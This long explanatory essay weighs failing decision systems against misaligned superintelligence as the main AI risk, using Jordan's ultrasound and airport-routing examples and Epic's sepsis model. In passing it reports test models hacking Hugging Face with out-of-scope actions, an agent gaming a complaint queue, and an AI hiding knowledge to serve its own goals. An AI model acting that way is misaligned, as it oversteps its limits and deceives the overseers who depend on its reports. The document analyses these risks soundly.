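# Failing Decision Systems or Misaligned Superintelligence as the Main Source of AI Risk

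## The dispute and its terms

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what the main danger is. Some fear large systems that draw conclusions from data and act on them badly. In such a system, a score developed for one population can be used to decide cases in another, with nobody tracking how uncertain it was, and the error spreads. Others fear an AI system that is more capable than people and pursues goals nobody meant to give it. Both worries go back years, but in the autumn of 2026 the two sides clashed directly in the press.

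### Autumn 2026

The dispute followed a summer of AI incidents. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test in an isolated environment. Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a similar announcement, and the two came about a week apart. Both companies paused some tests to add monitoring, as Fortune reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" in his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), because he expects AI systems to increasingly drive their own development over the next few years.

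Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He argued that the companies' safety work is too weak for the pressure it operates under, that researchers see the hazard and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Stanciuc points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) that Coxon did not call the safety work a sham.

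Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, added that more senior employees are generally more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

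Critics saw the warnings as advertising. Axios noted in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion, and saying a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. Outsiders have little evidence to judge by, because most of the people who have seen the unreleased models work for companies that benefit from the models' reputation. Neither a motive to exaggerate nor Coxon's sincerity settles whether the warnings are true.

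Michael I. Jordan entered the argument on 4 October in an interview with Arthur Cerf for the newspaper *Libération*, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026). Jordan is a pioneer of machine learning and a professor emeritus at Berkeley who now works in Paris at Inria, the French national institute for research in digital science. In 2016 the journal *Science* called him the most influential computer scientist in the world. In the interview, he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" but rejected the interviewer's word "absurd". He thinks far-fetched talk has its place but does harm once it dominates discussion of the technology. He attributed the Hugging Face hack mainly to bad engineering practices.

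In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved for more than 160 years. Imperatrice reported in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* (2026) that Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence is arriving and urged people not to hand society over to it. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, was not persuaded and pointed to physical and practical tasks that a child learns naturally and present systems cannot do, according to Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* On 30 November, in a podcast with Schrepel, *Michael I. Jordan on AI's Knowledge Problem*, Jordan expressed frustration with a debate split between people who want to build ever bigger models and people who fear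 that the machines will kill everyone.

### The vocabulary

Much of this disagreement runs through a handful of words that the parties use loosely.

*Inference from data* means using what has been recorded to make a claim about something that has not. A baker who has sold about 200 loaves on each of the last twenty Saturdays infers that she will sell about 200 next Saturday. A careful baker adds a margin, say 170 to 230, and remembers which sales the estimate is based on. If she opens a second shop in another town and bakes 200 loaves there because of the old numbers, she has made an *inference failure*, which is a wrong or overconfident conclusion. Her arithmetic was correct, but the inference failed because the data came from a different population of customers.

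A *decision system* is a set of people, data, models and institutions linked so that inferences made in one place drive decisions in many others. In credit scoring, for example, an agency uses payment records to score how likely a person is to fall behind on a debt, and a bank, a landlord and a telephone company all act on this score. Suppose a clerk files a stranger's unpaid bill under the wrong name. The victim loses the mortgage, the flat and the phone contract, and none of the three firms can see why the score fell. They lack its *provenance*, the record of where the data came from, what somebody inferred from it and whether that still applies. A decision system can also have a *feedback loop*, in which its outputs change the data it later works from. If the victim then has to borrow at a high rate and misses a payment, the agency records the missed payment and lowers the score again.

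The *infrastructure view* is the position that the main danger of AI comes from badly designed systems of this sort, not from a superintelligent agent. Jordan is its best-known defender in this dispute. By 2018 he was arguing for less hype and for building AI as a human-centred branch of engineering (AIhub, *What is AI?*, 2021).

An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. For example, a shop might tell an AI agent to shorten its queue of customer complaints, and the agent might close complaints unread because that shortens the queue fastest. Pachocki distinguishes two kinds of alignment. *Goal alignment* concerns whether the AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given, which includes trying to understand what people want. *Value alignment* concerns whether it follows general principles when orders are unclear or conflict, or when the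 situation is unlike anything in its training. In the long run, he cares most about value alignment, and he wants it to hold whether or not the AI believes people are supervising it.

An agent that refuses a refund because it misread the complaint has made an inference failure, while one that closes the complaint because it now aims to close complaints is misaligned. The customer gets no refund either way, and the two can be hard to tell apart from the outside. People have already described the Hugging Face hack in both ways. Pachocki treats it as a limit of alignment training, because the agents followed a rule against social engineering (tricking people into giving access) but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere. Jordan focuses on the people who set up the test, and says that they let the agents do whatever they wanted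 and encouraged it. Both accounts can be true, since a careless experiment can expose a badly trained model.

*Superintelligence* means an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program on an ordinary phone beats every living grandmaster, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have a similar lead over humans in almost everything, including research, engineering and dealing with people. The phrase "nearly all" matters because Wang looks at the hardest things AI can now do and LeCun at easy things it cannot, so they can draw opposite conclusions from the same machines. Pachocki's warning does not depend on the term, because he argues that an AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human capability, as long as it surpasses enough of them.

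*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, unrecoverable loss of humanity's prospects. It differs from other large risks because nobody could repair the damage. Permanently losing control of AI would be an existential catastrophe even if people survived. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September, expects that people will permanently lose control of a superintelligence if they build one without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die.

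Official definitions of *loss of control* differ on this point. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a summit in 2023, defines it as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment among the possible causes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares the two texts. An operator who cannot shut down a model for an afternoon meets the European definition, but only the International AI Safety Report's definition comes close to existential risk.

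The *agentic existential-risk case* is the argument that capable, goal-directed AI systems with unintended goals could take control from humanity or destroy it.

### What "main source" can mean

Both camps claim to have identified the main source of AI risk, and the phrase has at least three senses.

"Main source" can mean the source of the most harm now, which is measured by counting wrongful refusals, injuries and money lost to fraud. The September warnings were not about present harm. Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low, as Maxwell reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026), and Axios wrote that nobody was describing AI as an imminent high-level threat. Many Americans had soured on AI before the warnings over jobs, power bills and data centres, which are mostly complaints about the present.

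"Main source" can also mean the most likely cause of an unrecoverable catastrophe. No such catastrophe has happened, so people offer personal estimates instead of records. Those estimates are less precise than they look in headlines. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has given 10% to 20% for extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes far short of extinction. The most likely cause can also have a low probability. If every other cause had a one in ten thousand chance of producing such a catastrophe, a cause with a one in a thousand chance would be the main one.

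Or the phrase can mean the problem on which the next hour of work would do the most good. That depends on how bad the problem is, how much an hour can change, and who is already working on it. Pachocki lists three priorities for OpenAI but devotes his whole essay to the one he finds by far the most urgent, getting through the next period of AI progress with people still part of the process. Jordan's complaint that science fiction has taken over the discussion is also partly a claim about where attention should go. Amodei shares that complaint but not Jordan's conclusion. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he objects to talk of AI risk in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", but he takes the risk seriously.

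The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes risks that already cause documented harm from those that remain uncertain but could be severe. It classifies both unreliable systems and loss of control as malfunctions.

Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about the main source of AI risk. For example, a welfare inspector and an AI researcher might accept the same three invented figures: faulty software wrongly stops the benefits of 50,000 people a year, misaligned AI has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an unrecoverable catastrophe this decade, and failing decision systems have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one in the same period. The inspector names failing decision systems, taking "main source of risk" to mean whatever does the most harm now, while the researcher names misaligned AI, taking it to mean the likeliest cause of catastrophe.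 More evidence about AI would not settle their argument, because they disagree only about what the phrase means.

Which problem they should work on is a separate question. If a month's work on the benefits software would restore payments to 5,000 people, and nobody knows of any work that would change the one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe, the researcher has good reason to help the inspector and can do so without giving up any belief. But suppose a lawsuit has frozen the software for years, while a month of testing new models would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.99%. If the catastrophe would kill all of some eight billion people, that reduction would save 800,000 lives on average, which gives the inspector a reason to help the researcher instead. She may still refuse if, like many people, she distrusts calculations that multiply an enormous stake by a change in probability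 too small to measure. Their disagreement would then be about how to act under uncertainty, and it would also arise over the risk from asteroids.

### Three possible verdicts

The infrastructure view may *answer* the agentic existential-risk case, *sidestep* it, or be *compatible* with it. Suppose someone warns a town that the dam above it could burst. A neighbour who climbs up and finds the reservoir empty answers the warning. A second neighbour, who replies that the town's leaking pipes waste more money every year, sidesteps it, though he may well be right about the pipes. A third says that the pipes leak and that the dam may burst too, which is compatible with the warning.

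To answer the existential-risk case, proponents of the infrastructure view have to refute at least one of its premises, for instance that people can build superintelligent systems, that such systems would pursue goals of their own, or that people could not stop them in time. Refuting one is enough if the argument needs them all. Showing that a premise is unproven only lowers the probability of the conclusion, and even a low probability of extinction may be worth acting on.

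The view sidesteps the case if its defenders offer it as a rebuttal even though all its claims about decision systems could be true without casting doubt on any premise about superintelligence. This would be a flaw only in the reply, because the account of decision systems might still be correct and important.

Whether the two views are compatible depends on what "main" means. Failing decision systems and misaligned superintelligence cannot both be the main source of risk in the same sense, but they can in different senses if one does the most harm now and the other is the most likely cause of catastrophe. However, the infrastructure view, as defined above, includes the claim that the main danger is not a superintelligent agent, so a defender who thinks the views are compatible has to specify the sense in which that claim is true.

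The two dangers may also be connected, since a misaligned system could do its damage through the decision systems that people already depend on. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. If that is right, failing infrastructure might cause a catastrophe by itself. This possibility is close to the structural accounts, which trace the danger to incentives and institutions and do not require a single accident or a rogue machine.

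## The infrastructure view and its case

Jordan set out the infrastructure view in a 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published it in its first issue the following year, with eleven comments by other researchers and a rejoinder in which Jordan brought in economics. Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019) reproduces long passages from the essay and the rejoinder. Jordan's essay opens with a story about a hospital visit that already contains most of his later argument.

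### White spots on an ultrasound

Around 2004, Jordan and his pregnant wife went for an ultrasound. A geneticist pointed to some white spots around the heart of the fetus. She told them that the spots were markers for Down syndrome and that their risk had gone up to 1 in 20. They could find out for certain through amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb with a needle, but the procedure killed the fetus in roughly one case in 300.

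Jordan is a statistician, so he looked for the source of the numbers. A decade earlier, a UK study had established that the spots, which reflect a build-up of calcium, predicted Down syndrome. But the machine in his wife's hospital had a few hundred more pixels per square inch than the one in the study, and he concluded that the spots were probably noise. When he told the geneticist, she said this explained why the clinic had started seeing more Down syndrome diagnoses when the new machine arrived a few years before. The couple declined the amniocentesis, and a few months later Jordan's wife gave birth to a healthy girl.

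Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a change of machine can matter:

risk given spots = (sensitivity × prior) ÷ (sensitivity × prior + false-positive rate × (1 − prior))

The *prior* is the risk before the scan, the *sensitivity* is the share of affected fetuses that show spots, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of unaffected fetuses that show them. Jordan gave no figures for these, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose 1 fetus in 700 has Down syndrome and 20% of those show spots. Among 700,000 pregnancies, 1,000 fetuses are affected and 200 of them have spots. If the older machine also shows spots in 0.5% of the other 699,000, that adds 3,495 false alarms. If a woman's scan shows spots, her fetus then has a risk of 200 in 3,695, or about 1 in 18, close to what the geneticist quoted.

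Now suppose that the sharper machine picks up specks in 10% of unaffected fetuses.

| Illustrative figures for 700,000 pregnancies | Older machine | Sharper machine |
|---|---|---|
| Affected fetuses with spots | 200 | 200 |
| Unaffected fetuses with spots | 3,495 | 69,900 |
| Risk when spots appear | about 1 in 18 | about 1 in 350 |
| Fetuses lost if every woman who sees spots has amniocentesis | about 12 | about 234 |

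The spots multiplied the risk nearly forty times with the older machine and only double it with the sharper one, but the geneticist still tells parents 1 in 20. If all these parents choose amniocentesis because of that figure, the procedure kills more fetuses than the 200 affected ones it finds. The old figure would still be wrong even if the sharper machine also revealed more of the real markers. If it showed spots in all 1,000 affected fetuses, the risk would be only about 1 in 71.

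The arithmetic is more convincing than the anecdote. A healthy baby is weak evidence that the geneticist was wrong, since at a risk of 1 in 20, nineteen out of twenty babies would be healthy anyway. Jordan wrote that many thousands of people worldwide had received the same diagnosis that day and that a number of babies had died needlessly, but he based this on a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" that he did not spell out. The estimate is not absurd. The world then had roughly 360,000 births a day, so if clinics scanned a tenth of those pregnancies on sharper machines with a 10% false-positive rate, about 3,600 couples a day would have received false bad news. "Many thousands" would require the new machines to have been very widespread.

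It is hard to find anyone to blame. The British researchers described the machine they had, the engineers improved the picture, and the geneticist quoted a published risk. The clinic knew when its diagnoses had gone up, the manufacturer knew how the resolution had changed, and the laboratories that tested the fluid knew how many samples came back normal, but it was nobody's job to connect this information. A few hundred connected records would have exposed the mistake. Among 300 women with spots, a risk of 1 in 20 would mean 15 affected fetuses, but there would have been only about one if the true risk was 1 in 350. Jordan therefore blamed a medical system that measures things in one place and time and uses the results in another without keeping track of where they came from. A better geneticist, or a program that applied the British figure flawlessly, would not have corrected the error.

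### Imitating people and building infrastructure

The same essay divides what people call AI into three projects. *Human-imitative AI* is the 1950s aspiration to put something like human thought into a computer. *Intelligence augmentation* uses computers to extend what people can do, as a search engine extends memory and a translation program extends the ability to communicate. *Intelligent infrastructure* is a web of computation, data and physical things that supports transport, medicine, commerce or finance. The ultrasound clinic belonged to an early and badly built piece of intelligent infrastructure, no part of which imitated a person.

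Jordan's central claim about the three is that success in imitating humans is neither sufficient nor necessary for building good infrastructure. He uses self-driving cars to argue that it is not sufficient. Even if engineers built a car that drove exactly as well as a careful person, a city with a million of them would still need rules about who goes first, a way to reroute everyone when a bridge closes, and some agreement on which data the cars share. Jordan expects such a transport system to look more like air traffic control, though far more complicated, than like a crowd of drivers who each watch the road ahead.

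He supports the other half with history. Engineers worked out the principles for bridges and chemical factories directly. They did not begin by trying to create an artificial bricklayer, or an artificial chemist who would then design the factory.

The argument from cars is the stronger one because it holds no matter how good each car becomes. The historical argument has a gap because nobody in the nineteenth century could have built an artificial chemist, so the history of chemical engineering does not show what a factory owner would have done with one. An owner today can at least ask an AI system to help with the design. Jordan also wrote in 2018 that human-imitative AI was very far off, but neither half of his claim depends on that forecast.

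### Good advice given to everyone

In the rejoinder, Jordan uses an app that recommends routes to the airport to show how a system can fail even when each recommendation is sensible. The numbers here are invented for illustration. A thousand drivers set off for the airport at about the same time. The old road always takes 35 minutes. The motorway takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. With 500 drivers on each road, the motorway takes 30 minutes.

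While the app has one user on the old road, it recommends the motorway. She saves five minutes and slows everybody else by about a second. Then all thousand drivers install the app and it sends them all down the motorway, which now takes 40 minutes, longer than the slowest driver's trip took before. Fresher traffic readings do not fix this. If the app compares 40 minutes with 35 and sends the next thousand drivers down the old road, they spend 35 minutes there while the empty motorway would take 20. The app is in a feedback loop, because its recommendations now produce the traffic it is trying to predict. It is not misaligned in any interesting sense, since it is trying to find the fastest route for each user, as its makers intended.

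The operator could divide the drivers between the roads. Total travel time is lowest with 375 cars on the motorway, which then takes 27.5 minutes. But someone has to choose those 375, and a random draw may send a woman whose flight leaves in an hour down the old road and give a place on the motorway to a man who is three hours early. Jordan thinks technology companies go wrong here by assuming that a computer with enough personal data should work out what each user wants, an assumption he calls absurd. A person's hurry changes from day to day, and a company that tried to track it would come uncomfortably close to prying into private thoughts.

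He would let the drivers decide, in a market where stretches of road bid for drivers and drivers choose how much a faster trip is worth to them that day. The simplest version is a motorway toll, set so that exactly 375 drivers find saving 7.5 minutes worth the price. The woman with the flight pays the toll and the man with three hours to spare doesn't, so the road is allocated using what each of them knows about their own day, without anyone having to collect that information.

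However, how much a driver will pay in tolls depends on wealth as well as urgency. A rich man in no hurry can outbid a cleaner who is about to miss her flight. Jordan concedes that markets need regulation and are no panacea. He compares them to gravity, which sometimes brings down bridges but which no civil engineer can ignore. The comparison makes markets seem a little more unavoidable than they are, since a city cannot switch gravity off but can choose between a toll, a lottery and a railway line. Even so, anyone who builds a system that advises everybody has to allow for the effects of its advice, and cannot learn what drivers want from traffic counts alone.

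Jordan (2025), in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, gives a working example of such a market from the music business. UnitedMasters, a company on whose board he sits, connects musicians with listeners and with brands that want songs for their products and advertising. When a brand uses a song, the artist is paid immediately, and other brands can see how the audience reacted. The company has signed more than 1.5 million musicians, which is good evidence that musicians will join such a market but does not show how much most of them earn.

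### Three kinds of uncertainty

In the 2025 paper, Jordan also explains why he does not expect more data and computing power to fix such systems. He distinguishes three reasons a decision-maker may lack information, which call for different remedies.

*Sampling* uncertainty arises because the data cover only some of the relevant cases. If 60 of 100 patients respond to a drug, the true response rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. More data is the right remedy, since with 10,000 patients the margin shrinks to about one point.

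*Private information* is what another party knows and may have reasons to hide. Jordan writes that this kind of uncertainty tends not to go away as the sample grows, and gives the example of a buyer who tests products from self-interested suppliers. Suppose the test wrongly passes 5% of bad products, and a supplier earns $100 for each product that passes. If entering a product costs $1, a bad one brings in $5 on average, so suppliers submit everything they have. The buyer can learn the average quality of 10,000 past submissions very precisely, but those records do not contain what a supplier knows about the product now being tested. The average will also shift, because suppliers adapt to the buyer's rules.

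Changing the terms works better. If the buyer raises the entry fee to $6, a bad product returns 83 cents on average for each dollar staked, so a supplier who knows that a product is bad does not enter it. A good product that passes 80% of the time still returns more than $13 per dollar. The suppliers now screen their own products, using knowledge the buyer does not have. Statisticians call this kind of payoff an *e-value*, a quantity, calculated from data, whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis is that the product is bad. Stephen Bates, Jordan and two colleagues proved that a contract of this type is immune to gaming by suppliers exactly when its options take the form of e-values.

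Data can sometimes reduce private information. The buyer could pay to test each product for longer and bring the 5% down, but no laboratory test can measure how badly a driver wants to reach the airport.

The agentic case for existential risk also centers on a party that knows more than its overseer and has reasons to conceal what it knows. Jordan allows that this party may be an AI model, and that it may deliberately bias its answers to serve its own goals. He proposes arranging incentives so that the AI does better by being honest. This can work only if the AI has reason to keep dealing with the people it answers to, and those people can check at least some of its answers. He does not discuss whether anyone could hold a system far more capable than humans to such a contract.

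*Provenance* is the third source of uncertainty. A conclusion should become less certain when the data behind it are old, or come from far away or from a different source, and the white spots show what happens when nobody makes that adjustment. Jordan also cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structure. It is very accurate overall, but that accuracy holds for the sorts of protein that scientists have already studied, and researchers often care most about the others. In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos, Jordan and colleagues showed that for certain questions about unusual proteins, estimates based on AlphaFold's predictions had error margins so narrow that they missed the true value.

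Their correction, *prediction-powered inference*, combines many predictions with a few real measurements. Suppose a model predicts that 40% of 100,000 proteins have some feature, and a laboratory has measured 500 of them. Among those 500, the model predicted 42% and the laboratory found 30%. The method subtracts the 12-point error from the overall estimate, giving 28%, and widens the margin of error because only 500 measurements support the correction. It works if the 500 resemble the rest. The ultrasound clinic could have done something similar with its own amniocentesis results.

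David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, raised a related worry in the 2019 discussion. He described much of modern AI as "recycled intelligence", in which people record what they did in a task and a machine reuses those records to make new decisions. The results can be as good as a person's, or better because a machine does not tire, but they may also be systematically wrong. Donoho's example, reported in Conversable Economist, is the spellchecker, which can introduce as many errors as it removes when the writer is already a careful speller. Jordan liked the phrase as a description of supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers, but he excluded systems such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which learned by trying out vast numbers of moves in a simulator. Such systems can go beyond anything people have recorded, so warnings about stale human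 data apply to only part of what AI now does.

Jordan's complaint about language models combines these points. In the November podcast with Schrepel, he argued that the models have no error bars, that they sound equally certain whatever they tell a user, and that nobody tracks how old or how representative their data are. In his paper, he writes more cautiously that current models make "little use of any explicit notion of uncertainty", and that their talk of likelihood is partly an illusion, because they learned it from people who wrote that way. But if a model is right in 80% of the cases where it reports being 80% sure, the user has a usable error bar, even if the model learned to talk that way by imitation. Researchers can measure this, and Jordan cites a 2025 study in which Fengfei Sun and colleagues found the models systematically overconfident, more so, he thinks, than individual people.

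He also told Schrepel that a single model "sitting on a hill knowing everything" makes little sense, because people keep much of what they know local, for privacy or competitive advantage. In the airport example, even a far more capable system would still have to guess how much of a hurry each driver is in, though it might guess better than a toll-setter.

### Safety in the whole system

If a correct study, a better machine and a competent geneticist can together harm patients, then inspecting each one separately will not show whether patients are safe. Jordan drew this conclusion for AI in a May interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026), describing safety as a property of the whole system. He called language models "big statistical boxes" that turn inputs into outputs. He said that before deploying one, he wants to know what larger system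 it belongs to, whom it interacts with and how often.

Jordan therefore doubts that researchers always need to understand what goes on inside a model. If a bank uses a model to refuse loans, he would have the bank build a second program around it that finds similar past applicants. A woman who was refused could then see that people like her got loans after paying off a credit card, an explanation she can act on. A diagram of the model's internal calculations would not help her. Jordan thinks it is often enough for the model itself to behave predictably.

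But to establish that the model is predictable, the bank tests it on some cases and assumes that the rest will be similar. This inference from one population to another can fail, as it did with the British figure. An applicant unlike anyone in the tests may get a bizarre decision, and the second program will find no close neighbours to explain it. Anyone who takes provenance as seriously as Jordan does has a reason to want some understanding of how the model works internally as well.

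In the long run, Jordan wants a new branch of engineering. In the 2018 essay he pointed out that people built buildings and bridges long before civil engineering existed, and that some collapsed in ways nobody had foreseen. He thinks societies are now building systems of inference and decision the same way. In the 2025 paper, he credits chemical and electrical engineers with bringing complex phenomena under control by dividing systems into modules that people could understand. A team could then design a large plant piece by piece, trace a failure to one part and repair it, and let regulators and others have a say in how the plant developed. AI has nothing comparable yet, and he writes that "We are winging it." In the interview with Cerf, he also judged the Hugging Face hack by the standards of chemical engineering.

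He adds that those fields rested on solid foundations, Maxwell's equations for electricity and Schrödinger's equation for chemistry, and that AI has no equivalent. But universities were teaching chemical engineering by the end of the 1880s, and chemical engineers ran plants for a generation before Schrödinger published his equation in 1926. So a discipline for AI infrastructure may be possible without a fundamental theory, although its engineers would probably learn from accidents, as chemical engineers did.

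### Two objections from 2019

Most of the commentators in the *Harvard Data Science Review* agreed with Jordan, but two did not. Brendan McCord, who had worked on the US Defense Department's AI strategy, defended using the human brain as a guide for research, arguing that it is "exceedingly difficult to imagine what other intelligence there could be".

Jordan answered with a story about Martian computer scientists who look for something intelligent on Earth to copy and decide that a market is as much an intelligent entity as a collection of neurons. They notice brains first, but each neuron is so complicated that they despair of finding the principles behind it. Then they notice that almost every restaurant in a city has the ingredients for every dish on its menu, day after day. Nobody plans this, and farmers, drivers, wholesalers and cooks each make local decisions with a small part of the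 information. Yet the market adapts to bad weather, works in both villages and capitals, and has kept going for thousands of years.

McCord could make the obvious reply that a market consists of people with brains. Jordan anticipated this, saying that many market decisions do not require much from the person making them, so engineers could automate those and concentrate on the system as a whole. That is a fair answer about where researchers should look for ideas. It does not address whether a machine modelled on the brain would be dangerous, but McCord had not asked about that.

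McCord also accused Jordan of contradicting himself by denying an AI revolution while describing revolutionary change. Jordan replied that cheap data, rentable computing power and large-scale analysis are revolutionary forces, but that a revolution would also need solutions to the problems they have created.

Andrew Lo, a financial economist at MIT, wanted researchers to model people as they are, including their lapses, and then design programs that improve their decisions. He wrote that modern AI tools are too powerful to entrust to *Homo sapiens*. Jordan enjoyed the line and agreed that people are bad at statistics, prone to false positives and to confusing correlation with causation. But he considered Lo's programme intelligence augmentation under another name, perhaps "stupidity mitigation", and doubted that modelling a weakness is the best way to avoid it.

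Lo's case is stronger than this reply suggests, and the ultrasound story supports it. The geneticist noticed that diagnoses had gone up but apparently didn't ask why until a patient's husband mentioned pixels. A provenance record would have helped only if somebody had looked at it. Designers who understand how busy clinicians ignore slow changes could have built an alarm she would not miss, and that alarm would also be good infrastructure.

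### Allies with other reasons

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) criticizes the same target on political grounds. Jordan wrote it with six others, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political theorist Danielle Allen. They object to a vision of AI in which large autonomous systems outperform people in one field after another. They call this vision unproductive, because it pursues artificial measures of how well a machine replicates a human, and dangerous, because it tends to concentrate power, resources and decisions in an engineering elite. They want technology that builds on human creativity and cooperation instead.

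This danger is different from the one in the ultrasound clinic. Suppose a medical system tracks where every number comes from and reports accurate margins of error, but one company owns it and decides who gets treatment. The system would pass the test that the clinic failed, and Siddarth and colleagues would still object to it. The infrastructure view therefore includes at least two worries, bad inference and concentrated power, and fixing one may do nothing about the other.

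Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans (who also co-wrote the 2021 paper) come to the view from social science and psychology. In a 2025 *Science* article, they described large models as a new cultural and social technology and argued that people should not think of them primarily as intelligent agents. In their view, the models let people use information that others have accumulated, as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies did before. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail. On this account, a language model does something similar with text.

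Jordan makes nearly the same point when he describes a language model as a "collectivist" artifact. He argues that a user is dealing indirectly with the vast number of people whose writing went into the model, and that comparing a model to a culture is as reasonable as comparing it to a person. He draws the economic conclusion that those people should get something in return. Farrell and his co-authors are more interested in how such technologies have affected past societies.

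*AI as Social Technology* extends the historical argument by dating the Singularity, the supposed point at which technology transforms human life beyond recognition, to the Industrial Revolution two centuries ago. It describes the result as messier than anyone could have known. It expects the future to be messy too, as imperfect technologies collide with imperfect social systems, with consequences that are impossible to predict. This unpredictability is a good reason to study decision systems as they spread and to distrust detailed stories about an all-powerful machine. But it also means that nobody can rule out catastrophic consequences, so the essay's argument gives no grounds for ranking a superintelligent agent below failing infrastructure as a source of risk.

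## How large decision systems fail, with measured cases

Jordan's ultrasound story rests on one family's experience and a calculation he never spelled out. Other failures of decision systems are better documented. In some, people applied a conclusion in a setting where it did not hold. In others, a system learned from the effects of its own decisions, somebody mistook predictions for measurements, several judges made the same mistake, or trouble in one part of a system spread to the rest.

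### Conclusions carried to a new setting

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases used to build a system and the cases it now handles. Patterns in the old cases may not hold in the new ones. The system still produces scores in the usual format, and users still trust the accuracy measured on the old cases, so any harm can go unnoticed for years.

Predicting sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a well-studied example. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise while it develops. Epic Systems, which supplies software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, developed a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. It based the program on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of hospitals adopted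 it.

In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction program on their own patients. They compared its scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. They measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

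At the alert threshold the team examined, the program raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, 843 of which involved sepsis. A doctor who followed up every alert would have seen about eight patients for each real case. The program raised no alert for the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two thirds of the total. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, only 7% of all cases.

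The move to a new hospital explains only part of the drop. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also one of the model's inputs, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the score, and the program would get credit for predicting what the doctor already knew. The Michigan team removed scores that came after clinicians had stepped in. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients. This case is less clear-cut than the ultrasound one because what was being tested changed along with the patients. Hospitals needed the model to find patients whose sepsis doctors were about to miss, but Epic had tested whether it could tell whom doctors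 would treat for sepsis.

Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the original model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the program did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

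Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had done so. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently alongside it. The new version is clearly better, but its scores are still not comparable between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff at the University of Michigan would have to respond to any score of 14 or more, while those at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could wait for 37. Using Emory's threshold at Michigan would miss patients who should be checked.

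The new version also produces many false alarms. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within 12 hours. In August 2025, three years after the new version came out, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one. Neither study measured how many patients died because of a missed alert or survived because of a correct one, so the size of the harm is unknown.

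### Systems that learn from their own effects

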